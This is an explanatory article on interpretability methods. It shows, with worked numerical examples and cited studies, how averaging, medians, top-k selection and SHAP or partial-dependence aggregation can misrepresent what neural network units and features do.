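# How pooling single-input explanations can mislead about what a neural network's units do

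## How do many single-input explanations become one summary of a unit?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its developers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, and nobody writes down what each part of the network is for. Interpretability research tries to find that out after training. In a common approach, researchers choose a single neuron, run the network on a large dataset, explain what the neuron did on individual inputs, and condense those explanations into one description, such as "detects dog ears".

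That last step, pooling, takes evidence from many inputs and returns a single score, picture, set of examples or sentence. Large networks have hundreds of thousands of neurons and datasets have millions of inputs, so researchers can hardly avoid pooling. But a pooled summary can contain a pattern that no single explanation had, and it can lose an effect present on every input.

A unit is any internal component that gets its own summary. It may be a neuron, an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words) or a feature that a second model learned to extract.

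### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units, A and B, and one output:

A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₂)

output = max(0, A + B − 2)

A unit's activation is the number it produces on one input. On the input (2, 1), A has activation 3, B has activation 1, and the output is 2.

For a single input, an attribution scores how much one part of that input or one unit contributed to a result. One simple method, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by the rate at which the result changes with it. For unit A on the input (2, 1), x₁ gets 2 × 2 = 4 and x₂ gets −1 × 1 = −1, which add up to A's activation of 3.

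Ablation measures a unit's effect by replacing its activation with a reference value, often zero, and running the rest of the network again. When A is set to zero on the input (2, 1), the output drops from 2 to 0, so A's effect there is 2. The table repeats this calculation for two more inputs. Its last column gives a quick estimate of the ablation effect, found by multiplying A's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

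| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation of A | Attribution of A to x₁, x₂ | Output | Effect of ablating A | Gradient estimate of that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 4, −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 6, −1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 3.33, −0.67 | 2.33 | 2 | 2.67 |

Even here, the bottom row summarizes the rows above it poorly. On (1, 3), A is silent because x₂ is large, and A would be 2 if x₂ were zero. But gradient times input gives x₂ a score of 0 on that input, because a silent unit has a gradient of zero. The mean of −0.67 therefore understates how strongly x₂ can suppress A.

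Ablation and a similar method, activation patching, are slow in a large network because each unit on each prompt needs its own run. Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on a contrasting input. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the effect of this replacement by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output score. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every unit at once. Nanda offered the method as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests.

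The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the unit. In the small network, it predicts that ablating A on (2, 1) will lower the output by 3, but the output can only fall by 2 before it reaches its floor of zero. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in real language models to the same source, the nonlinear steps after the unit, rather than to the unit's own nonlinearity. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which favours the method, found only a weak match between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27). The match also depends on the model, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation in one model that controls robots.

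### Units with several meanings

Real units are messier than A. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire strongly for several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic only if it fires strongly for two distinct concepts and interventions on those activations change the behaviour connected with both. By this stricter definition, a page of examples cannot establish on its own that a neuron is polysemantic, because it contains no information about the effects of interventions.

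The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. This works as long as each concept is present only rarely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to undo the overlap. It learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a large dictionary.

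Researchers pool evidence about latents much as they do for neurons, but rewriting a network's activations as latents loses information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even an accurate summary of every latent would therefore leave out part of what the original network does.

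### Averaging, selecting and aligning

The explanations of one unit on n inputs are e₁, …, eₙ. A function P takes all n explanations and returns one pooled summary, S = P(e₁, …, eₙ). Most choices of P average the explanations, select from them, align them, or combine these operations.

Averaging the explanations typically produces a mean importance score, such as the average effect of patching an attention head over many prompts of one task. Averaging can remove an unwanted effect. In one of Nanda's examples, GPT-2 has to work out whether John or Mary receives a bag, and a bias in the model favours "John" whatever the sentence. The bias accounts for about a third of the model's preference on a single prompt, but it cancels when Nanda averages over pairs of prompts that swap the names' roles.

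The same arithmetic can hide a real effect. Suppose we ablate A by setting it to its mean activation, 2.67, instead of zero. The effects on the three inputs become 0.33, −2.67 and 2.33, which average to 0. Someone who saw only the averages would call A important when it is set to zero and irrelevant when it is set to its mean.

Averaging also does not remove errors that have the same sign on every input. The gradient estimates in the table are too high on both inputs where A fires, so their mean is too high as well. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's error in language models likewise tends to recur across prompts of the same task. More prompts would not have fixed the averages, but a correction learned from a few exact measurements cut the averages' error by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements.

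Selection keeps some inputs and drops the rest. The most familiar result is a page of top-k examples, the k inputs in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built such pages for neurons of OLMo-7B, an open language model, with k = 16 and a sample of about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text and code. A text can appear only once in a list, even if the neuron fires strongly at several places in it. This limit and the choice of dataset both affect what a reader sees. The dataset can matter a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on where the text came from.

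Another such decision is whether to rank activations separately by sign. Neurons in OLMo-7B multiply two numbers, a gate and an input term, and either can be negative. One neuron in the last layer has output weights that correspond to the word "again". Its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, and the examples near either extreme have no obvious connection with "again". When both numbers are negative, which happens about 17% of the time, the neuron often fires where "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once". Its activation in these cases never exceeds 1.58, so a page that ranked all activations together would have left these examples out. Gerstner and Schütze found them because they ranked each combination of signs separately.

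Aligning explanations means shifting or rotating them so that matching parts overlap, and then averaging. The summary S is the mean of Tᵢ(eᵢ), where Tᵢ is the shift or rotation applied to explanation eᵢ. The standard example comes from genomics, where the explanations are scores for each letter of a DNA sequence and concern the whole network's prediction rather than one hidden unit. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that picks out short high-scoring segments and groups similar ones. The average of the aligned segments is a motif, a short pattern that researchers can compare with known binding sites of proteins. Unlike a plain average, this one depends on shifts computed from the explanations themselves.

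### Summit, an early system that pooled both activations and attributions

Many systems chain several of these steps. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) set out to summarise how the image classifier InceptionV1 represents each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. Their units are channels. A channel applies one learned pattern detector at every position in an image, so it produces a grid of activations rather than a single number.

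Summit first takes the maximum of each channel's grid. Hohman and colleagues preferred this to the mean, which might dampen a relevant channel, but it means a channel that fires at one spot can score as highly as one that fires across the whole image. For each image, Summit then rescales the scores in each layer to add up to 1 and marks the strongest channels until they account for 3% of that total. Finally, it counts how often each channel is marked across all images of a class. Marking a fixed number of channels per image would have been simpler, but it would have included weak channels wherever one channel dominated.

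For connections between layers, the system measures how strongly each channel in one layer feeds a channel in the next and records a fixed number of influences per image, the five largest. A graph algorithm then combines the two sets of counts and extracts the channels and connections that look most important for the class.

The finished graph is easy to read. For the class "tench", a yellow-brown fish, it surprisingly contains a channel that appears to detect hands holding a fish. But the graph does not show that it was made by taking a maximum over positions, rescaling, and applying two different cut-offs. Other reasonable settings could have produced a different graph from the same network and images.

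### What a summary is supposed to answer

Hohman and colleagues concluded that the tench prediction depends on the hands channel, which is a stronger claim than that the channel often fires on pictures of tench. Summaries of units tend to conflate three questions: what makes the unit fire, what it does to the output when it fires, and how much it matters to the network overall.

Top-k examples help answer the first question, output weights and patching help answer the second, and the third requires ablations over a broad range of inputs. The first two answers can differ widely, as they do for the "again" neuron. Its output weights point towards "again", but a negative activation reverses their direction, and about 68% of its activations combine a positive gate with a negative input term. In that state the neuron pushes the model away from "again", and its strongest examples come just before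 adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The label "promotes *again*" would therefore fit the weights but be wrong about what the neuron does most of the time.

An accurate account of when a unit fires can also mislead about how important the unit is. In 2017, researchers reported that a single neuron in a network trained to predict text tracked whether the text was positive or negative. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites later work in which ablating this "sentiment neuron" had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment. But in a 2019 study that the paper also cites, ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

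A unit may matter even if ablating it has little effect, because other units may carry the same information and make up for the loss. Neither selectivity nor a single ablation is enough to determine how much a unit matters.

A useful test of any pooled summary is whether it would look different if the claimed property were absent. Leavitt and Morcos describe how saliency maps, heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, mostly failed this test. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' parameters with random ones, and many of the saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network. They looked sensible because edges look important to people, regardless of what the network had learned.

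The tench graph has a similar weakness. Suppose a network detected hands but didn't use them to recognise a tench. If many training pictures showed anglers holding their catch, the hands channel would still fire often and receive strong input from channels for people and fish. Summit's counts could be much the same, because the system never removes the channel to see whether the prediction changes. The conclusion about tench may well be right, since Sharkey and colleagues cite separate research from 2019 in which image models did identify fish by the fingers holding them. But the support for it comes from that research rather than the graph, and ablating the hands channel would test it directly in InceptionV1.

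## Which properties survive a mean, a mean of absolute values, a median or a top-k cut?

Ablating the hands channel on many pictures of tench would produce a separate effect for each picture, and researchers would still have to pool them. The statistic they choose can determine which unit looks most important, even if every single-input score is correct.

The next example uses three new units, A, B and C, unrelated to the small network above. Each has an attribution score on each of ten inputs, and on every input the three scores add up to their network's output minus a fixed baseline.

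| | Scores | Mean | Mean absolute value | Median | Mean of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 on inputs 1–5, −1 on inputs 6–10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 on all ten | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 8 on input 6, 0 on the others | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Column total | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Output minus baseline | 1.2 on inputs 1–5, 7.2 on input 6, −0.8 on inputs 7–10 | 1.0 | 1.64 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

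C ranks first by the mean, A by the mean absolute value, and B by the median. C also ranks first by the mean of the two highest scores, and by a wider margin. All four calculations are correct, but each measures a different property of the scores.

C has the highest mean because it supplied 8 of the 10 points by which the outputs together exceeded the baseline. The mean suits questions about totals and keeps the sign of the net effect, but it doesn't show how the effect is spread across inputs. A unit that scored 0.8 on every input would have the same mean as C. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) notes the same problem with averaging a feature's activations over the words of a sentence. Effects of opposite sign also cancel, so A's mean is 0 even though A moves the output by 1 every time.

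The mean absolute value measures how far a unit moves the output on average, in either direction. It is the usual way to summarize SHAP, a popular attribution method, over a dataset. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that the resulting ranking leaves out direction and uncertainty. A low value means that large effects are rare, but they can still occur. A unit with a mean absolute value of 0.8 can score 8 or more on at most 10% of inputs, and C does so on exactly 10%.

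The median describes the middle of a unit's scores. C's median would be the same whether its one large score were 8 or 8,000, which is useful if that score is an error but misleading if responding to that one input is all the unit does. A's median of 0 is halfway between its two middle scores, −1 and +1, although none of A's scores is 0.

The top-two mean measures how strongly a unit acts on its top two inputs and ignores the other eight. It also depends on whether scores are ranked by signed value or by absolute size. If C had scored −8 instead of 8, ranking by signed value would select two scores of 0 and leave out the largest effect in the table, while ranking by absolute size would include it.

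A pooled ranking may also differ from the ranking on every input. By absolute size, the order is A, B, C on nine of the inputs and C, A, B on input 6. The mean absolute value gives A, C, B, which occurs on none of them.

### Only the mean keeps sums intact

Write aᵢⱼ for the score of unit j on input i, f(xᵢ) for the output and b for the baseline. If the scores on each of n inputs sum to f(xᵢ) − b, then

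Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − b.

The first step only changes the order of addition. In the table, the means 0, 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 1.0, which is also the mean of the output minus the baseline.

The other columns don't add up. The total of the absolute means is too high because it counts effects that offset each other within an input, such as A's −1 and C's 8 on input 6. Dividing each absolute mean by that total gives percentages (50%, 10% and 40%), but these are not shares of the output. The top-two means are taken over different inputs for different units, so their total doesn't apply to any input or group of inputs.

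None of these summaries records which units act together. If C's 8 moves from input 6 to input 1, where A scores +1, every summary entry for A, B and C stays the same, but the median of the output minus the baseline falls from 1.2 to 0.2 and its top-two mean rises from 4.2 to 5.2. Both now happen to match their column totals, but only the mean does so wherever the 8 falls.

Averaging over more inputs also cannot make scores additive if the single-input scores are not. In the small network of the previous section, ablating A on the input (2, 1) lowers the output by 2, and ablating B lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 3, but the output is only 2, because both units are needed to clear the threshold.

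### The baseline can erase the direction of an effect

On each input, SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus a baseline, which is the average output over a background dataset. SHAP treats the features' values as becoming known one at a time, and fills in the unknown ones with values from the background dataset. A feature's score is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all possible orders.

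If researchers pool over the same dataset they use as background, the features' signed mean scores must therefore sum to 0. In a linear model, each feature's own mean is also 0, however much the feature matters.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied a similar situation in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using the latents of a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They computed each latent's SHAP value for the classifier and averaged it over 2,000 reviews. Then they ablated latents in 100 of the reviews, measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed, and compared the effects with both the averages and each review's own SHAP values.

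Many latents with a high average were inactive in a given review, so ablating them had no effect. Among the active latents, the averages ranked size of effect about as well as the review's own scores did (mean rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.20, not a significant difference). With a small nonlinear classifier, the averages ranked it better than the review's own scores (0.37 and 0.08). The reviews' own scores had a weak positive correlation with the signed effects (0.14 for the linear classifier), while the averages had a negative correlation (−0.31).

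Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, but their formula for the linear classifier suggests a more specific cause. To get a latent's mean SHAP value, the formula subtracts the latent's mean activation in 100 background reviews from its mean activation in the 2,000 pooled reviews, then multiplies the result by its classifier weight. Both samples were drawn at random from one collection, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The size of the mean SHAP value is still informative, because chance differences are larger for latents that vary more and the weight multiplies them. The raw weights kept the direction. In a second test, which raised activations instead of removing them, the weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects, compared with −0.05 for the mean SHAP values. A different background might therefore have preserved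 more of the direction, though the study covers only one model, one autoencoder and one task.

In a test with a known answer, pooling did not make SHAP values worse at detecting which latents were involved. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing an opinion to neutral sentences and checked whether SHAP values picked out the latents whose activations had changed. Pooled and single-sentence values both ranked a changed latent above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they instead deleted the only opinion word from a sentence, both figures fell to about 51–52%, close to guessing.

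Even with a sensible baseline, a mean needs enough inputs. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use a standard inequality to work out how many. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the mean of independent scores lies within t of its true value, it is enough to take

m = (range of the scores)² × ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

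Suppose A's scores always lie between −1 and 1 and C's between 0 and 8. For 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.2, the formula requires 185 inputs for A and 2,952 for C. Binder and colleagues study layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a fixed total score backwards through the network. In its simplest variant, the scores are never negative and sum to 1, so their range is at most 1 regardless of the network's weights. Other variants allow negative scores, and the guaranteed range then grows exponentially with depth. With a common setting (β = 1), it is 786,432 for a ten-layer network. A range that large makes the guarantee useless, even if the averages settle quickly in practice.

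### What counts as one observation?

A mean and a sum rank units identically when every unit has a score on every input. The rankings can differ when some units have more scores than others, as happens with words in a collection of documents.

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) pooled the results of Anchor. This algorithm keeps one word of a document in place while a language model replaces others at random. If the classifier's decision nearly always stays the same, the word is an anchor. Anchor makes mistakes, so a very common word will sometimes be wrongly identified as an anchor. Summing therefore favours common words that the classifier ignores, while averaging favours rare words, because a word that occurs only once gets the highest possible score if it is an anchor there.

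Mor and colleagues proposed a compromise. They assume that Anchor is right about an anchor with probability α and that the mistakes follow the general distribution of words. Before a final smoothing step, a word's score is

(1/α) × (its share of all anchor occurrences) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all other occurrences).

The figures below are invented, for a collection with 1,000 anchor occurrences, 100,000 other occurrences and α = 0.5.

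| Word | Anchor occurrences | Other occurrences | Sum | Average | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 0 |
| "refund" | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.039 |
| a name that appears once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |

Only the compromise ranks "refund" first. Mor and colleagues tested lists of top words on a filter for spam reviews of toys and games by deleting the words and measuring how far the filter's confidence fell. Their list did better than those from sums and averages. But the test averages over all documents in a class, including those that contain none of the words, so it favors common words. A rare word can score only slightly, even if it is decisive where it appears.

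Researchers face the same choice with units, which differ in how often they fire. C's mean is 0.8 over all inputs and 8 over the inputs on which it fires.

Pooling also requires deciding whether an input with large scores should count for more than one with small scores. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) presents Global Attribution Mapping, which counts every input equally. The method divides each score's absolute value by the total for that input, which removes both the sign and the overall size. It then treats each input's scores as a weighted ranking, groups inputs with similar rankings, and reports each group's size and most central ranking.

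For the ten inputs in the first table, rescaling gives A, B and C weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0 on nine inputs, and 0.11, 0.02 and 0.87 on input 6. The average weights are 0.76 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.09 for C. C ranked first by the plain mean but now ranks last, because input 6, where it has its one large score, counts no more than any other input.

Grouping can avoid this averaging, but the result depends on how the method measures the distance between rankings. One of its two options, a weighted version of Kendall's tau, takes each pair of features that two inputs rank in opposite order and adds

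wᵢ × wⱼ,

where wᵢ is the product of feature i's weights on the two inputs. Between input 6 and any other input, the reversed pairs are A–C and B–C. C's weight is 0 on the other inputs, so its product is 0 and so is the distance. This version cannot tell input 6 from the rest, although a different unit dominates there. The other option, based on Spearman's rank correlation, gives a small distance of 0.09.

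The method did well on a problem without such zeros. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network on data in which one feature determined the label for half of the cases and a second feature for the other half. From 2,000 test cases, the method recovered groups of 953 and 1,047, with weights of 0.93 and 0.07 for the two features in the first group and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Averaging the two groups' weights in proportion to group size would have hidden this difference, giving about 0.47 and 0.53. When the true split was 75% to 25%, the method found 72% to 28%. However, Ibrahim and colleagues had designed the data to contain exactly two groups.

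### Sums and medians can select different circuits

The choice of statistic also affects which parts of a real language model researchers report. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that supposedly produces one behaviour. To find one, researchers typically score every connection on many prompts, pool each connection's scores and keep the connections with the highest results.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats averaging explanations over prompts as estimating a population mean from a sample. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. For quick gradient estimates of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

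They also ran the same procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with sums and with medians. For working out who receives something in a sentence, as in Nanda's John and Mary example, the sum selected 7 connections and the median 6. They report an overlap of 0.18, which means the two circuits shared only 2 of 11 distinct connections. The choice mattered much less for subject-verb agreement, where the sum selected 25 connections, including all 21 that the median selected.

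The sum and the median produced circuits with equal error on the usual test. On the first task, both circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 69% of prompts, and on the second, on 75%. These circuits were all poor, so their equal error isn't evidence that the choice of statistic is harmless. On a third task, predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, both circuits had an error of 20%, the sum's with 16 connections and the median's with 10.

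A connection has a score at every position in a prompt, so some pooling happens before scores are combined across prompts. To measure how much summing over positions overstates a connection's importance, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) compares rankings by the sum of absolute scores with rankings by the largest absolute score.

### Can researchers drop a feature with a small score?

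A zero mean does not justify discarding a unit, as A shows, and neither does a zero median, as C shows. The mean absolute value is zero only if every score is zero, but for SHAP even that is not enough. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero on all the data while the function still depends on it there.

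They found their examples with linear programming, but one with two features is small enough to check by hand. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 4x₂),

and suppose the data contain only three points: (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each with probability 1/4, and (0, 1) with probability 1/2. The outputs there are −1, 1 and 0, so on the data f simply equals x₁.

With two features, the SHAP value of x₁ is the average of two changes:

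- Learning x₁ first: the expected output starts at 0. SHAP then fills in x₂ from the data, where it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The factor 1 − 4x₂ is therefore 1 or −3, with an average of −1, and the output changes by −x₁.
- Learning x₁ after x₂: with only x₂ known, the expected output is 0, because x₁ averages 0. Learning x₁ changes it to x₁(1 − 4x₂).

The SHAP value of x₁ is half the sum of these changes, or −2x₁x₂. This is 0 at all three data points because either x₁ or x₂ is 0 at each. The same calculation for x₂ gives x₁(1 − 2x₂), which has a mean absolute value of 0.5.

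A researcher who trusted this ranking would wrongly keep x₂ and drop x₁. On the data, x₁ alone determines the output, whereas x₂ is the same at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), where the outputs are opposite. The error arises because SHAP fills in x₂ independently of x₁, and so evaluates f at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which never occur in the data. The values of f at those points cancel the real effect of x₁.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values over those missing combinations too. Their extended distribution is the product of the marginals, so each feature keeps its own frequencies but varies independently of the others. Researchers can do this by shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing SHAP values. In the example, (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each get probability 1/8, and the SHAP value of x₁ at those points is 2 or −2. Its mean absolute value rises from 0 to 0.5,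 equal to that of x₂.

This repair has two proven guarantees. First, a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended distribution if and only if the function does not depend on that feature there. These points include all the real data, so a feature whose SHAP values are all zero is safe to drop. Second, suppose the function has d features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's SHAP values are computed over the extended distribution, and their mean absolute value over that distribution is at most ε, then some function that does not use the feature matches the original with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error.

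The second guarantee is weak when there are many features. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25/d². For 100 features, that means a score below 0.000025.

The guarantee also applies to error on the extended distribution, and the error on real data can be larger. If ten yes-or-no features always match in the data and each answer is equally common, the all-yes row makes up half of the real data but only 1 in 1,024 rows after shuffling. A function could be badly wrong on that row and still have a small average error over the shuffled rows. Units in the same layer often fire together, so the same problem could arise if researchers applied the repair to unit activations.

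The counterexamples prove that a zero score can be misleading, but not that this is common in trained networks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that published studies mostly use these scores to study the top features and are cautious about discarding the rest. But someone could exploit the weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work from 2020 that made an unfair model look fair by exploiting the fact that SHAP evaluates models on inputs outside the data.

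Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, choose which channels to discard from recordings such as those of body sensors. They pool each channel's attributions in two ways, as the absolute value of the mean and as the mean of the absolute values, and keep only channels that score highly on both. This rule would deliberately discard a channel that behaved like unit A, because they regard mixed signs as a mark of uncertainty.

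They tested the method on synthetic recordings with 40 channels, 20 of them informative. The label in each recording depended on signals in two randomly chosen informative channels, so each informative channel mattered in only about a tenth of the recordings. Their simplest attribution method ablates each channel, using background values as the reference. With ablation, the method kept 19 of the 20 informative channels when the background was an average of typical recordings from each class, but only 4 when the background was all zeros. With SHAP, it kept 9 and 2. No version kept an uninformative channel.

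Serramazza and colleagues did not score the two pooling rules separately, so their experiment cannot show which is better. But they used the same rules in every version, and with the zero background the rules discarded at least 16 of the 20 channels that determined the label.

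## When do opposite effects disappear in an average?

Unit A in the ten-input table moved the output by 1 on every input, yet its mean score was 0. Those scores were invented, but some units behave like A because of the function they compute. Take a unit that computes

u(x) = (w·x)²,

where x is the list of input values, w is a list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each value times its weight. Let w have length one, so that its squared entries add up to 1. The unit fires strongly when x points along w or in exactly the opposite direction, and it is silent when x is at right angles to w. An accurate summary should therefore recover w, at least up to its sign.

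The gradient of u is 2(w·x)w. It lies along w on every input where the unit fires, so almost any single explanation gives the right direction. Now suppose that the input values come independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then w·x also has mean 0 and variance 1. Writing E for the mean over inputs,

E[gradient] = 2 E[w·x] w = 0.

For every input x, the input −x is equally likely and has the opposite gradient, so adding more inputs only brings the average gradient closer to zero.

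The direction survives if researchers multiply before they average. The outer product of a gradient g with itself, ggᵀ, is a square table of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢ × gⱼ. Reversing g changes the sign of both factors, so the table stays the same. Its mean is

E[ggᵀ] = 4 E[(w·x)²] wwᵀ = 4wwᵀ,

because the mean of (w·x)² is 1. This matrix has one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so a standard eigenvector calculation returns w or −w, which describe the same unit.

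For w = (0.6, 0.8), the mean outer product has diagonal entries 1.44 and 2.56, and both off-diagonal entries are 1.92. For w = (0.6, −0.8), the diagonal is the same, but the off-diagonal entries are −1.92. The mean absolute gradient is 0.96 for the first input value and 1.28 for the second in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish these two units.

The cancellation depends on the dataset as well as the unit. If w·x had a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, the mean gradient would be w. A network can also produce the cancellation without a squaring step. Two ordinary units that fire on opposite signs of w·x can feed a third, which then computes the absolute value of w·x and has the same symmetry.

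Spike-triggered averaging, a method from neuroscience, fails on such units too. An experimenter presents random stimuli and averages those that came just before a neuron's spikes (electrical pulses). Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, cite de Boer and Kuyper (1968) for the method. If the neuron's firing rate is (w·x)², the stimuli x and −x produce equally many spikes, so they cancel and the average is zero. For standard normal stimuli, integration by parts shows that the spike-triggered average always equals the mean gradient of the firing rate divided by the mean rate, so one is zero whenever the other is. The variance of the stimuli before a spike still reveals w, because it is 3 along w and 1 in every direction perpendicular to w.

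### Steep individual curves can average to a flat line

Partial dependence plots, a popular way to explain models of tabular data, have the same weakness. Suppose a model predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. An analyst takes one record from the data, changes only the hour of the day, and plots the prediction for each hour. This gives an individual curve for that record, and the average of the curves for all records is the partial dependence curve. When the individual curves have different shapes, their average can misrepresent them, a problem that Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call aggregation bias in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. The usual cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

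Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, illustrate this with a formula that, without its noise term, is

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·[x₃ > 0].

The bracket is 1 if x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise, and all three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for x₂ is −5 on half of the inputs and +5 on the other half, so the average curve is flat. Their method also plots the standard deviation of the slopes, which is 5, showing that x₂ matters.

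For x₃, the mean and standard deviation of the slopes are both 0, which has been taken to mean that x₃ is not related to the output. But when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.5, moving x₃ from below zero to above zero raises the output from −2.5 to 2.5. The slopes miss this change because it happens in a single jump. Individual curves would show the jump, which goes up for half of the inputs and down for the other half.

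*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) reports that, in records from a Washington bike-rental scheme, whether a day is a working day has no average effect on predicted rentals. But the effect depends strongly on the hour, with more rentals on working days in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), three importance measures rank working day as the second most important predictor in the same dataset.

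The average curve for the hour peaks at the morning and evening rush hours, but it is wrong for both kinds of day because the peaks are higher on working days and disappear on other days. An average can also hide cases where no feature matters. *GRANITE* (2026) finds that every feature's curve is flat early in the morning on working days, although the curves for the whole dataset are not.

More data will not stop opposite effects from cancelling in an average. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) consider partial dependence curves shifted to have a mean of zero. For a fixed model, such a curve varies from sample to sample only if the feature interacts with others. Its variance equals the variance of the curves for individual records, divided by the number of records. An unstable curve can therefore be a useful warning that the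 individual curves disagree, but with many records the curve becomes stable even though they disagree as much as before.

### Splitting the inputs until the curves agree

Regional methods replace one average curve with several. The version by Herbinger and colleagues works like a decision tree. It measures how far the individual curves lie from their average, tries splitting the records by each of the other features, and keeps the split that reduces this distance most. It then repeats the search within each part until further splits barely reduce it.

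To avoid splitting the data on noise, the method first shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, and measures how much the individual curves disagree by chance. In the bike data, only the curves for hour and working day disagreed more than they did with shuffled outcomes. Splitting the data once by working day removed 88% of the disagreement for these two features.

Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, were less successful on the same records with a neural network. A typical individual curve for the hour differed from the average by 96 rentals before splitting and by 55 afterwards, even though the method split the data by temperature and year as well as working day. One average curve per feature explained 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions, and adding the regional curves raised this to 90.2%. Splitting the working-day curve by hour would have added 5.5 percentage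 points on its own, but it added nothing once the hour curve had been split, because both splits describe the same interaction.

Such splits can matter for fairness. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool, had given to 3,373 defendants. On average, the model predicted only slightly higher risk for African-American defendants than for white defendants. The method then split the data by age and number of prior crimes, and the gap was larger in two of the four groups: people over 32 with more prior crimes, and younger people with fewer.

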